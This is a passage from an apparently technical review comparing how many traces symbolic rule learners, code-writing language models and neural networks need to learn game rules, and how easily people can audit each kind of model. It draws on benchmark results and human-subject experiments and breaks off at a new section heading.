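Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, developed a rule learner for this case, called OneLife. They tested it on a version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. A language model writes many small laws from a single play-through. Each law has a condition and an effect on one part of the game. Laws may disagree. For example, one law has skeletons standing still, and another has them moving at random. OneLife combines them by giving a value v the probability

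P(v) ∝ φ₁(v)^θ₁ × φ₂(v)^θ₂ × …

where φ₁(v) is the probability that the first law gives to v, θ₁ is that law's weight, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner adjusts the weights to fit the recorded play, which reduces the influence of laws that predict badly.

In the main test, each model had to pick out the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, the rest of which broke the game's rules. OneLife ranked the true state first in 18.7% of cases. PoE-World, an earlier method that also combines many small programs, did so in 10.8%, and random scoring did so in 8.5%. WorldCoder, which writes a single program and assumes nothing happens by chance, never ranked the true state first. On a score that also gives credit for ranking the true state second or third, OneLife beat PoE-World in 16 of 23 scenarios, each testing a game mechanic such as collecting wood or fighting.

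All the learned baselines are symbolic, so this experiment does not compare rules with neural networks. The version of PoE-World in the test used OneLife's laws and differed from OneLife only in how it weighted them. OneLife was wrong more than four times out of five, even though it received the game's full state in structured form and did not have to interpret a screen.

The model was nevertheless good enough for some simple planning. Khan and colleagues compared two plans in each of three scenarios, and each time OneLife's simulation ranked them in the same order as the real game. In one scenario, the player could make a sword before fighting two zombies or attack at once. The simulation estimated the damage per second at 2.03 with the sword and 1.67 without it. The real figures were 2.0 and 1.0, so the simulation ranked the plans correctly but greatly overestimated the damage rate for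 attacking at once.

### Simulators for Atari games

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write a complete simulator for each of four Atari games. The model worked from selected moments of recorded play and a file describing the objects, the controls and the fixed layout, such as the position of walls. To test a simulator, the researchers held down one control for 8 frames (16 in Skiing) in both the simulator and the real game. A prediction counted as correct only if the player's character ended up at exactly the same pixel in both. The test ignores enemies and other objects.

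On Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game with ladders and ropes, Mind-Studio's accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. These figures cover only the actions chosen by one planner, a language model that picks moves using the simulator's predictions. The choice of planner affects the scores because it determines which situations come up. With three other planners, Mind-Studio scored between 42% and 66% and PoE-World between 7% and 13%. With a fifth, Mind-Studio scored 0% and PoE-World 11%. On states from random play, Mind-Studio scored 16% and PoE-World 5%.

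PoE-World is symbolic. The neural baseline is a general-purpose language model that predicts the next state directly, without writing code or being trained on the game. On Montezuma's Revenge with the first planner, it correctly predicted the next state for 2% of the chosen actions. But on a second score, which covers every action the planner could have taken, it averaged 21.5% across the five planners, slightly better than Mind-Studio's 18.6%. With the first planner, it was right 99% of the time when the player did nothing and never right when the player moved left or right, while Mind-Studio predicted those sideways moves correctly nearly half the time. An average over all actions can therefore favour a model that mainly predicts that the player will stay still.

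Mind-Studio's lead also varied between games. On states from random play, it got 98% of predictions right in Assault, a shooting game, against 33% for PoE-World and 0% for the language model. In Alien, PoE-World did better, with 23% against Mind-Studio's 16%.

More accurate predictions did not always help the planner. The first planner reached five of the eight goals in Montezuma's Revenge with each of Mind-Studio, PoE-World and the language model. It reached no more goals when given the real game's outcomes instead of their predictions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, the real outcomes led to all eight goals, while each of the three learned models led to only five.

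## Which needs fewer traces?

Programs that learn explicit rules have often needed far fewer traces than neural networks. SIFT recovered working rules for 12 planning problems from five traces each, whereas OthelloGPT learned from 20 million games. Part of the difference is that a rule learner chooses among far fewer candidates. But many rule learners also start with knowledge that a network has to learn from its traces, so comparing trace counts can exaggerate their advantage.

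### Why a small rule language helps

Suppose a learner has a finite list H of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right. It receives m independent examples and picks any candidate that fits them all. A candidate is bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases.

A bad candidate fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If the list contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance at or below δ, the learner needs

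m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a million candidates, an error of at most 1% (ε = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this comes to

(13.8 + 3.0) / 0.01 ≈ 1,700 examples

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a trillion candidates would raise it to about 3,100. Greater accuracy has a larger effect, since an error of at most 0.1% would take ten times as many examples.

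Aguilar Martín applies the same argument to programs to bound mistakes in the part of a code world model that infers hidden information. There are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs of at most ℓ bits. For programs of up to 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, about 690,000 games without a mistake would guarantee with 95% confidence that a random game has at most a 1% chance of reaching one. If someone finishes the program before collecting the games, there is only one candidate, and 300 games without a mistake give the same guarantee. Checking a finished program can therefore take far fewer traces than guaranteeing a program that a learner picks from a huge set.

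The calculation assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. If the rule language can't express it, the learner may find nothing that fits, however many examples it gets. The calculation also assumes that the examples are independent and free of errors, and that the learner can search all the candidates. Neighbouring moves in a game resemble each other, so 1,700 moves from 30 games provide less information than 1,700 moves from separate games. The 1% figure applies only to situations that arise in the same way as the examples, so rules learned from random play may do worse in skilled play.

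The same formula gives unrealistically large numbers for neural networks. If each of OthelloGPT's 25 million weights takes 16 bits, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% requires about 28 billion examples under the bound. The network's training games contained at most 1.2 billion moves, yet its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but a learner may need far fewer. It therefore explains why a small rule language can be learned from little data, but doesn't prove that a network needs more.

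### How often must a network see a rule at work?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and must work out the rules and goal by playing. Onoda and colleagues identified 69 "mechanics" in 20 of the 25 public games. A mechanic is a rule for how an action or interaction changes part of the screen, such as a tile that rotates whatever is placed on it. Each time a mechanic operates, the network gets one exposure to it.

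The researchers added code to the games that logs which mechanics operate at each step and which cells they change. They scored predictions only on those cells, so copying the last screen would score zero.

The network has 35 million weights and was first trained on recordings of people playing 16 or 17 other games. It was then given one recording of an unfamiliar game, which ended when the player completed the second level or earlier. At every step, it predicted the next screen, received the real one, and adjusted its weights 20 times using recent and older steps. The table compares it with five alternatives that were given the same recordings. A mechanic counts as learned if accuracy reaches 80% and stays at or above that level until the last exposure.

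| Method | Accuracy before any exposure | Accuracy over all exposures | Mechanics learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network that keeps learning | 3.7% | 69.1% | 81% |
| Same network without updates | 1.8% | 18.4% | 14% |
| Same network without pretraining | 3.9% | 35.0% | 49% |
| Pretrained network with a running memory instead of updates | 0.8% | 24.0% | 16% |
| DreamerV3, an established neural world model, with updates | 14.2% | 25.9% | 9% |
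| Looking up similar earlier cases | 0.1% | 32.9% | 23% |

The best network learned about four in five mechanics, half of them within about 80 exposures. The median over all 69 mechanics was 74 exposures, but this median is a poor way to compare methods because it counts each mechanic the network never learned as learned at its last exposure. The network without updates had a median of 114, which mostly reflects the length of the recordings.

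Neural world models usually need between 10,000 and 100 million interactions with a game, so one recording is very little data. The pretrained network also improved quickly, correctly predicting 42% of the changed cells over its first four exposures to a mechanic, compared with about 14% without pretraining. Pretraining on more games helped steadily, but using more than two recordings of each game added little.

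The network learned more than the look of each game. When the researchers excluded a mechanic's own exposures from the updates, accuracy on that mechanic stayed close to that of the network without updates. They also trained the network on one recording and tested it on others. After 10 to 19 exposures, it predicted about 80% of the changed cells for key presses in new situations and about 70% for clicks on new targets. For clicks in the second level, which the training recording had not reached, it predicted only about 40%.

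After learning how an object moves, the network often predicted that the object would pass through walls, an error typical of a half-learned rule. The first time something blocked a move, the network correctly predicted no change in only 58% of the cells that should have stayed the same, compared with 89% for the network without updates. Someone writing the rule as code would have to add a condition about obstacles, and a network has to learn the same condition from failed moves. An accuracy of 80% is also a much weaker standard than the exact rules SIFT learns.

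### Learning from accepted and rejected moves

*AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers from scratch on a simpler task. The board has 36 squares, nine pieces that differ in shape and colour, and a bucket at each corner. The player puts pieces into buckets, and a hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. For example, each colour may have its own bucket, or the player may have to use the buckets in clockwise order.

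The researchers described the board to the network in two ways. One has a map for each colour and each shape, showing where it occurs. The other lists each piece's colour, shape and position. The table gives medians of five training runs for four of the 18 rules.

| Hidden rule | Moves: maps | Moves: list of pieces | Episodes: maps | Episodes: list of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each piece goes to the nearest bucket | 273 | 667 | 14 | 33 |
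| Each colour has its own bucket | 9,527 | 565 | 426 | 17 |
| Buckets in clockwise order | 32,638 | 738 | 3,592 | 53 |
| Shapes in a fixed order, any bucket | 2,377 | 4,530 | 14,145 | 3,294 |

"Moves" is the number of moves before the network's first run of consecutive accepted moves, normally ten. "Episodes" is the number of boards before the average error rate over ten boards falls to 25%. The two measures can differ widely. In the last row, the network using maps had its first run after 2,377 moves but took 14,145 boards to reach the 25% error rate. That is more than 127,000 moves, since clearing a board takes at least nine. When Mathew and colleagues required a run of 15 accepted moves, the "Moves" count for this rule rose to 124,342.

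Neither count measures a world model directly. A player can succeed by finding one acceptable move at a time, without being able to predict which other moves the game would accept. Even the count of boards allows one move in four to be wrong. The study also has no symbolic learner, so it can't show how many moves one would need.

The way the board is described can greatly change how many moves a learner needs. For the colour rule, describing the board as a list of pieces reduced the number of moves by a factor of 17, although both descriptions contain the same information. A learner that already knew that colour alone determines the bucket would need even fewer. Three rejections for one colour leave only one possible bucket, so it could work out the whole rule after at most 12 rejected moves. The choice of vocabulary gives a symbolic learner this kind of advantage before it sees any traces.

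### Taking the rules text away

Language models that write game programs can start with a larger advantage, an English description of the rules. Aguilar Martín withheld this description and gave models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series only records of random play. The two unfamiliar games were a small chess variant, which Lehrach and colleagues had published after the models' training data ended, and Trike, an abstract game of placing discs. A run succeeded if the program passed the acceptance test, usually with a sample of 40 games.

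Without the rules text, no program passed in five runs on either the chess variant or Trike. On a larger version of tic-tac-toe, two of five runs passed, which Aguilar Martín attributes to the model recalling the rules. With the rules text, the smaller GPT-5.4 model succeeded in four of five runs on both the chess variant and Trike. Without it, the model confidently wrote a Trike program with the wrong rules, although when asked directly, it replied that it did not reliably know how to play the game.

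In a second set of experiments, Aguilar Martín supplied all the rules of the chess variant except one, which awards the win to the player with more pieces if the game reaches 100 moves with both generals still on the board. The models then received examples chosen to show this rule. With 54 examples from real games, both models produced programs that were 95.9% accurate on the test, but neither program contained the missing rule. With 120 artificial examples, the smaller model's accuracy was 91.6% and the larger model's fell to 0.4%, apparently because it tried to fit situations that can't arise in play. When the written rules included the missing one, the model wrote it correctly at once.

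Each of those conditions had only one run, but a larger experiment had the same result. In 120 runs that started with 40, 120 or 200 games and drew new games for every round of repairs, no program learned the missing rule. Aguilar Martín found and corrected a flaw in this test. The error messages left out the right answers, and the prompt showed only the first 30 steps of the traces, so it never included a game's hundredth move. In 12 further runs, the messages showed the correct result beside the program's wrong one. All 12 programs still lacked the rule. Nine reproduced about 99.9% of the recorded steps and failed only where the missing rule applied.

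More data might not have helped these models. The traces already included cases where the rule applied, without which no learner could have recovered it. The rule is also short, so a search through a small language that could count pieces and moves might have found it. The sample-size bound assumes such a search, but a language model does not perform one. These programs used few traces, but their success came mostly from the rules text.

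In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) trained a language model with only 4 billion weights to play games without any rules text. The model starts with a list of actions. As it plays, it writes down rules in plain English and regularly revises them. Its success rate reached 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake, a small navigation game. A version that received the true rules but no training won 26% of its Minesweeper games.

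Some of that improvement came from training the model's weights, so the written rules don't account for all of it. The games are also famous, and the model's earlier training may have covered them. Wang and colleagues report that the model mastered Frozen Lake within ten episodes, but their learning curves count weight updates rather than games, so it is hard to compare how much play it needed with how much other learners need.

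### Stronger models and unfamiliar puzzles

*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 newer language models on puzzles with hidden rules. The player submits a path drawn across a grid, and if the path breaks a rule, the game highlights the cells where it went wrong. This feedback contains more information than an ordinary trace. The best model, Anthropic's Fable-5, solved 24% of the levels in 17 private games.

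The main score, which ARC-AGI-3 also uses, is relative human action efficiency. A solved level earns roughly

(human actions / model's actions)²

so a model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. Unsolved levels earn nothing, later levels count for more, and the maximum is 100.

The researchers put the true rules in the prompt for eight other games to separate finding the rules from using them. They also tried a prompt of the same length with only general advice.

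| Model | No extra text | General advice | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

Opus-5 solved the first five levels in all 40 runs when it had the rules, so its main difficulty was finding the rules. But it also solved those levels in 30 of 40 runs without the rules or the general advice, with at most 300 actions per level. A strong model can evidently infer many rules from a little play, although four of the eight games combine rules from a published video game that may have appeared in Opus-5's training data. Qwen3.8-27B gained almost nothing from the true rules, so its low score is weak evidence of how much data it would need to find them.

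Letting models run code raised scores sharply. On the private games, Opus-5 went from 30.6 to 68.1 with a more elaborate set of tools. Some of this gain came from brute force: when Ning and colleagues left out levels where code had submitted three or more paths in one turn to see which worked, the score fell to 55.3. When they kept only levels that the model solved without using code to find the moves, it fell to 4.4. A program can solve a puzzle by searching for a path that works, so higher scores with code don't necessarily mean the model found the rules from less evidence.

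### Agents that write rules while they play

Several 2026 systems infer the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games as code, without being given written rules. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had GPT-5.5 maintain a Python model of each game, test it against everything it had seen, and plan with it. The agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1.

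Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, added a way to choose informative actions. Their agent keeps notes in English about possible objects, rules and goals, along with a Python program that simulates the game. Whenever the program makes a wrong prediction, the agent uses the case as a counterexample and rewrites the code. It also counts what each action has done to each type of object in each context. If an effect has occurred C times in n trials and m effects are possible, the agent estimates its probability as

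(C + 1) / (n + m)

With two possible effects, the agent gives the observed effect a probability of 2/3 after one trial and 11/12 after ten trials with the same result. It therefore stays unsure about actions it has rarely tried. Mixed results are also useful, because if the game involves no chance and clicking the same type of tile only sometimes changes its colour, the agent's description must be missing something that affects the result.

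This system solved 20 of the 25 games and scored 78.4 with up to 2,000 actions per game. The same language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.5 without the system. Removing the counts lowered the score by 20 points. The traces an agent collects depend on what it tries, and well-chosen experiments can replace a lot of random play.

It is less clear that the rules need to be code. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared four versions of a simpler agent on the same games. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, the third had to simplify that program regularly, and the fourth also had to check that the program reproduced every recorded screen exactly. All four could run code.

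| Language model and effort | Text | Text and program | With simplification | With exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with exact checks always scored highest, though sometimes by a small margin, and it used much more computation. Requiring a program without those checks lowered the score in three of four cases. Each score comes from one attempt at each game, so the small differences mean little. A newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, completed every level with exact checks, using fewer than half as many actions as people. At its highest effort setting, it also completed every level with only the text description, using 41% fewer actions than people.

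These are small amounts of play, but the language models had an enormous amount of training before they played. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol were also released after the public games. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked web searches, but a model might still recognise a game from its screens. The study did not include the benchmark's private games.

The scores also don't show that rules in text or code need fewer traces than a network. On the same public games, Onoda and colleagues combined their network with a simple exploration program and scored 0.46 over the first 1,000 actions. The exploration program alone scored 0.15. With perfect predictions in place of the network, it scored only 1.39, because it had no way to work out the goal. So most of the gap between 0.46 and 78.4 must come from something other than how quickly each system learned the rules.

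### The evidence side by side

None of the comparisons gives a rule learner and a neural world model the same traces. In the table, "unmatched" means no other row uses the same games and kind of input. The last column describes the conditions that the remaining rows share.

| Learner | New data | Information supplied | Result | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | Five random traces per problem | Every object involved in each action | Rules passed every test in 12 of 14 problems | Unmatched |
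| OthelloGPT | 20 million random games | Names of the moves | Top choice illegal 0.01% of the time | Unmatched |
| Code world models of Lehrach and colleagues | Five random games | Rules in English, program format, language model's training | All new moves correct in 5 of 10 games | Unmatched |
| Language models tested by Aguilar Martín, without rules text | Random play only | Program format, language model's training | 0 of 5 runs passed on each unfamiliar game | Same games as the next row |
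| Language models tested by Aguilar Martín, with rules text | Random play | The above and the rules in English | 4 of 5 runs passed on each game with GPT-5.4-mini | Same games as the previous row |
| Pretrained network of Onoda and colleagues | One recording per test | Recordings of 16 or 17 other games | Learned 81% of mechanics | Same recordings as the next row |
| Network of Onoda and colleagues without pretraining | One recording per test | No other games | Learned 49% of mechanics | Same recordings as the previous row |
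| Transformers of Mathew and colleagues, colour rule | 565 or 9,527 moves | List of pieces or maps of the board | First run of accepted moves | Two descriptions of the same game |
| Opus-5, tested by Ning and colleagues | Up to 300 actions per level | Language model's training, with or without the true rules | Cleared 40 of 40 runs with the rules, 30 of 40 without | Same games with and without the rules |
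| Agent of Courtis and colleagues | Up to 2,000 actions per game, chosen by the agent | Language model's training | Solved 20 of 25 games | Unmatched: different language model and action limit from Rodionov's |
| Rodionov's agents with GPT-5.6-sol | Fewer actions than people needed in total | Language model's training | Solved all 25 games with text alone or with exact checks | Same games and language model for both versions |

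## Which can a person check?

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy, or count the traces it needed, without understanding how it works. But a person who can inspect the model may find errors in situations the tests didn't cover. Auditing a model involves finding its errors, predicting what it will do in new cases, and correcting it.

### Auditing rules, programs and networks

Suppose a learner of the key-and-door game has picked up a false rule, under which a player who has waited twice can open the door without the key. A rule list would then contain two lines about opening:

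- *open* is legal if the player has taken the key
- *open* is legal if the player has waited at least twice

Anyone who knows the game can see that the second line is wrong. They can also predict that the model will accept *wait, wait, open*, and they can correct the model by deleting the line.

The same mistake may be harder to see in a program. One function might count the waits and another might use the count to decide whether the door opens, so the reader has to trace the count between them. The count may also have a proper use elsewhere, in which case removing it would cause a new error. But programmers can run the code one step at a time and repeat the acceptance test after every change.

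A network has no line about waiting, so researchers would first have to suspect that waiting matters. They could then train a probe to read the number of waits, and change that number inside the network to see whether *open* becomes more likely. Even if this exposed the error, correcting the explanation would not correct the network. They would have to alter the network's weights or activations, or train it on more traces, and then check whether the explanation still held. Knowing which neurons follow a rule is not always enough to remove it. Singh and colleagues found that switching those neurons off in OthelloGPT often fails to rule out the move.

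Anyone can predict a single case with any of these models by running the model and looking at the output. An audit needs predictions about whole classes of cases, such as every position in which the player has no key. A person can read such a prediction directly from the two-line rule list. With a network, the prediction is reliable only if the explanation holds in positions that nobody has tested, which is where simplified stand-ins for networks sometimes fail.

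### Must an explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always gave the same output as the model, people could use the explanation and would not need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and someone who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it in any given case.

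This objection applies to the kind of explanation Rudin has in mind, a separate model meant to reproduce most of the network's behaviour. It applies less well to an account of one part of the network. An example is the claim that certain OthelloGPT neurons mark discs as the opponent's without checking how the line ends. That claim leaves out nearly everything the network does, but it can still be true, and it points to a fault.

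Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, but they don't show how the network uses those parts. In Rudin's example, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Rudin similarly concedes that the maps can be useful for finding which parts of an image the network ignores. If a map showed that a network ignored one corner of the Othello board, researchers would know where to look for illegal moves.

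If an explanation points to a fault in a network trained on a game, researchers can test it by setting up a position where the fault should cause an illegal move and running the network. If the explanation was wrong, they have lost only a little time. But this only tests faults that the explanation reveals. To conclude that the network has no faults, they would need a complete explanation, and Rudin's argument against such explanations is still a good one.

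*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* counters that some problems have no adequate readable model, and cites an argument that doctors should use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin thinks the trade-off between accuracy and readability is largely a myth when the data have meaningful features. In a project on power failures in New York, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more than changing the algorithm, because it exposed problems in the data that the team could then correct.

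*Stop comparing spells* tests this position with a hypothetical case in which a readable model detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one detects 85%. It first answers that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the readable model. That may be true, but a hospital would still have to decide what to do while the gap exists.

Board games recorded as facts about pieces and squares are the sort of data Rudin means, but video games recorded as screens are not. In video games, replacing a network with readable rules can lower the score slightly or a great deal. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) extracts rules from networks that play Atari games. These rules choose moves rather than predict what happens next, but the comparison is still useful. When the networks received exact object positions,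 one scored 93.0 in Boxing and its rules scored 91.2. In Pong, where the best possible score is 21, one network scored 19.0 and its rules 15.0, while another scored 17.0 and its rules −15.8. When the system had to find the objects on the screen itself, the best rule set for Boxing scored only 51.8.

### Are symbols readable because they have names?

So far, the comparison has assumed that people can understand rules by reading them. Wentworth disputes this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, using a standard causal diagram. In the diagram, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. A computer would make the same calculations if the variables were called x1 to x5, and nothing in the diagram guarantees that the variable called "rain" follows the actual rain,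 even though the labels make the diagram look easy to understand. On this view, understanding a model means connecting its internal symbols to things in the world, and that problem is the same for logic as for neural networks.

One reader of the post objected that people can work with huge symbolic models, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's software for simulating light. But people wrote those models and chose names that match what they mean. Another reader thought a program learned from data, which might contain a million meaningless variable names, would be only slightly easier to understand than a neural network. Someone else replied that even such a program has separate parts, so people can prove things about it more easily and simplify it without changing what it does. Some readers accepted the post's main point but thought the title overstated it, because a difference in degree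 can still matter.

The STRIPS Transformer, the network whose weights can be rounded into rules, can learn symbols without names. Núñez-Molina and colleagues report that in one run on Blocksworld, its rule for stacking block A on block B required three facts, labelled only p2, p80 and p99. The researchers could translate a fact only if it appeared in the description of a starting state or a goal. This let them work out that p2 meant "B is clear", but p80 and p99 appeared in neither description, so they could not translate them.

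The learned stacking rule requires p99 and makes it false, as the true rule does with "the hand holds A", so p99 probably means that the hand holds A. The learned rule also requires p80 but leaves it true, whereas the true rule makes both of its preconditions false. A reader could look for more evidence in the other rules, for example by checking whether picking up A makes p99 true. Until then, a person can apply the stacking rule step by step but can't tell whether it is correct.

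This supports Wentworth's point about names but not the larger claim. The number p99 is as meaningless as a number inside any network, but a reader can list every action that requires or changes it and be sure the list is complete. This is harder to do for a direction in OthelloGPT's activations.

### Experiments with people

In 1988, Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions with more data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the data themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) endorses this approach because it lets researchers test whether people understand a rule by checking whether they can use it correctly.

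*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments of this kind. In the first, 78 students who had taken a course in the logic language Prolog read rules for four family relations, such as grandparent. Each relation was called p, so the students had to work out what it meant. They answered seven questions about each relation and tried to name it.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Mean score with a correct name | Mean score with a wrong name |
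|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised a relation did better on the questions, although they may have recognised it because they understood the rules. "Ancestor" was the hardest relation, despite its short definition, because the definition refers to itself (a parent's ancestor is also an ancestor). Muggleton and colleagues also found that the rules were easier to understand with the words "father" and "mother" than with codes. In contrast, the rule learner built by Benterki and colleagues did just as well with codes.

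The second experiment disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in invented chemistry. Twenty-two students tried to find the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on new cases. After they saw the rules that the ILP system Metagol had learned, their average rose to 5.24. Practice may explain a little of the improvement, but a separate group of 21, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, still averaged 4.33.

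Longer rules can do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) first tried to teach people noughts and crosses with explanations based on learned rules. They found no consistent effect in three groups, partly because most adults already knew the game. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource.

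The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, whose first results were neither very good nor very bad. Everyone practised on nine positions and saw the right answers. Half of them also saw explanations, in words and pictures, generated from the rules. The results depended on how far ahead the player had to look:

- For wins in one move, the explanations made no clear difference.
- For wins in two moves, they helped. The rule is to make a move that leaves the player with two threats and the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one.
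- For wins in three moves, people who saw the explanations did worse than people who did not.

The rule for three moves has seven clauses when written out in full. Ai and colleagues estimate from people's descriptions of their strategies that the online participants could take in about two clauses, and a small group of students about four. They suggest that people learned part of the long rule and then applied it badly. This is worrying for auditing, because every clause was readable and the rule was correct.

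*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), a more recent experiment, used language models to write the explanations. An ILP system learned how to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. The best test eliminates about half of the possible faults. The researchers analysed results from 144 people in three groups, none of which received the rules themselves. One group learned from examples alone, another also received explanations written by language models, and the third received short explanations written by an expert.

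Neither the expert's explanations nor the longer ones by language models made a significant difference overall, either on circuits or on two related problems. In an exploratory analysis, the expert's explanations helped people who had done well on their first test question. The language models' explanations did not help even this group, although other language models had rated such explanations highly. Such ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing people.

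All these participants were trying to apply or learn from correct rules, whereas an auditor has to consider that the rules may be wrong. None of them had to repair a rule or work with an explanation of a neural network. The experiments show that people can use short learned rules, but not whether an explained network would be harder to audit.

### Why a missing rule is harder to find than a wrong one

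One experiment did ask people to find faults. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. They judged sets of constraints on a team's movements in a grid version of capture the flag. For each set, they decided whether every plan that satisfied the constraints would win, no plan could satisfy them, or some plan could satisfy them and still lose.

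People were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers. They were right more than half the time when the constraints guaranteed a win, but less than half the time when the constraints allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, without checking what else the constraints allowed. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but were just as confident when wrong. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a tree did not significantly improve accuracy, although many people preferred the English version.

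The participants were new to the task, and constraints on a plan are not the same thing as the rules of a game. But a set of constraints that allows a loss has failed to rule something out, and a game model with a missing condition has the same defect. Suppose a model of the key-and-door game contains this line:

- *take* is legal if the game has not ended

The line is wrong because it omits the condition that the player has not already taken the key. It still looks reasonable, and a reader who compares each line with the game can easily overlook the omission because none of the written text is false. To notice it, the reader has to remember the condition and look for it. In an unfamiliar game, the reader may not know that the condition exists.

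Omissions are especially hard to spot in some notations. STRIPS rules don't state what an action leaves unchanged, so if a learner misses an effect, the rule looks the same as if the action had no such effect.

A fixed format can make some gaps more obvious. When ILASP returned no rules for the end of Untwisty Corridor, a reader would have seen an empty space where the ending should be. But a gap is harder to notice when a game can end in several ways and the model lacks one of them. The programs in Aguilar Martín's experiments had code for ending and scoring the game, and lacked only the rule that counts pieces after 100 moves. A person could have read all that code and found nothing wrong unless they compared it with the written rules.

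A gap in the explanation of a network is also ambiguous. If researchers find no neurons for one of the 1,036 lines that can make an Othello move legal, the network may not have learned that line, or it may detect the line in a way they have not discovered. A rule model makes predictions using only the rules it lists, so a person can tell that it does not use a missing rule.

Siu and colleagues recommend that designers show example runs next to a specification. This could help with learned game rules, since software can generate games the model allows. A reader who misses the gap when reading the rule for *take* might notice it immediately in a game that begins *take, take*.

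### Length, exceptions and generated code

Ai and colleagues recount in their paper on the Island Game that programs learned decision trees for chess endgames decades ago, but chess experts struggled to understand the trees because they were so complex. A later system limited each definition to about seven clauses, based on estimates of human short-term memory.

Helper concepts can shorten a rule set. In the experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, the definition of great-grandparent needs three rules with the concept of a parent and eight without it, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. The shorter version helped only students who saw codes and had not yet tried to name the relation, and the effect was small and not statistically significant. Variables can shorten a rule set much more. Núñez-Molina and colleagues could replace block names with variables to generalize the rules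 their SB Transformer learned for the larger Blocksworld, and four such general rules cover all 128 actions.

Unstated exceptions also make rules harder to check. In a decision list, each rule applies only if no earlier rule did, so the tenth rule has nine unstated exceptions. In a decision set, each rule applies independently of the others. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which people wrote descriptions of what both kinds of model predict. Their descriptions were three times as accurate for decision sets as for decision lists, and took less time to write.

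Even a short decision tree can mislead people about why it gave an answer. Suppose a tree first checks whether the player has waited and then, on both branches, whether the player has the key. For a player who has waited and has the key, the path suggests that opening the door requires both, when the key alone is enough. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations read directly from decision trees and decision lists can contain any amount of such unnecessary detail, and concludes that readable models also need explanations worked out by a computer. For both kinds of model, a program can quickly find a minimal set of reasons that is guaranteed to be correct.

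Code written by a language model usually looks much easier to read than a list of numbered facts, because the model gives functions and variables sensible English names. These names help when they describe the code accurately, but they can make mistakes harder to see when they don't. For example, a function called `is_legal_move` may leave out a condition, and a reader who trusts the name may not look inside. Replacing the names with arbitrary labels before an audit would remove this risk, but the experiment with family relations suggests that it would also make the code harder to follow.

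A reader might instead ask a language model to summarise the code in English. Although the code is a rule model, the summary would be a post-hoc explanation and could misdescribe the code. Ai and colleagues had this problem when choosing explanations for their circuit experiment. For one of the three tasks, language models gave high ratings to some explanations that ignored the circuit's structure, which was essential to the learned strategy. The researchers found the error by comparing the explanations with the strategy before showing them to anyone.

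## Why can a model fit every trace and still have the wrong rules?

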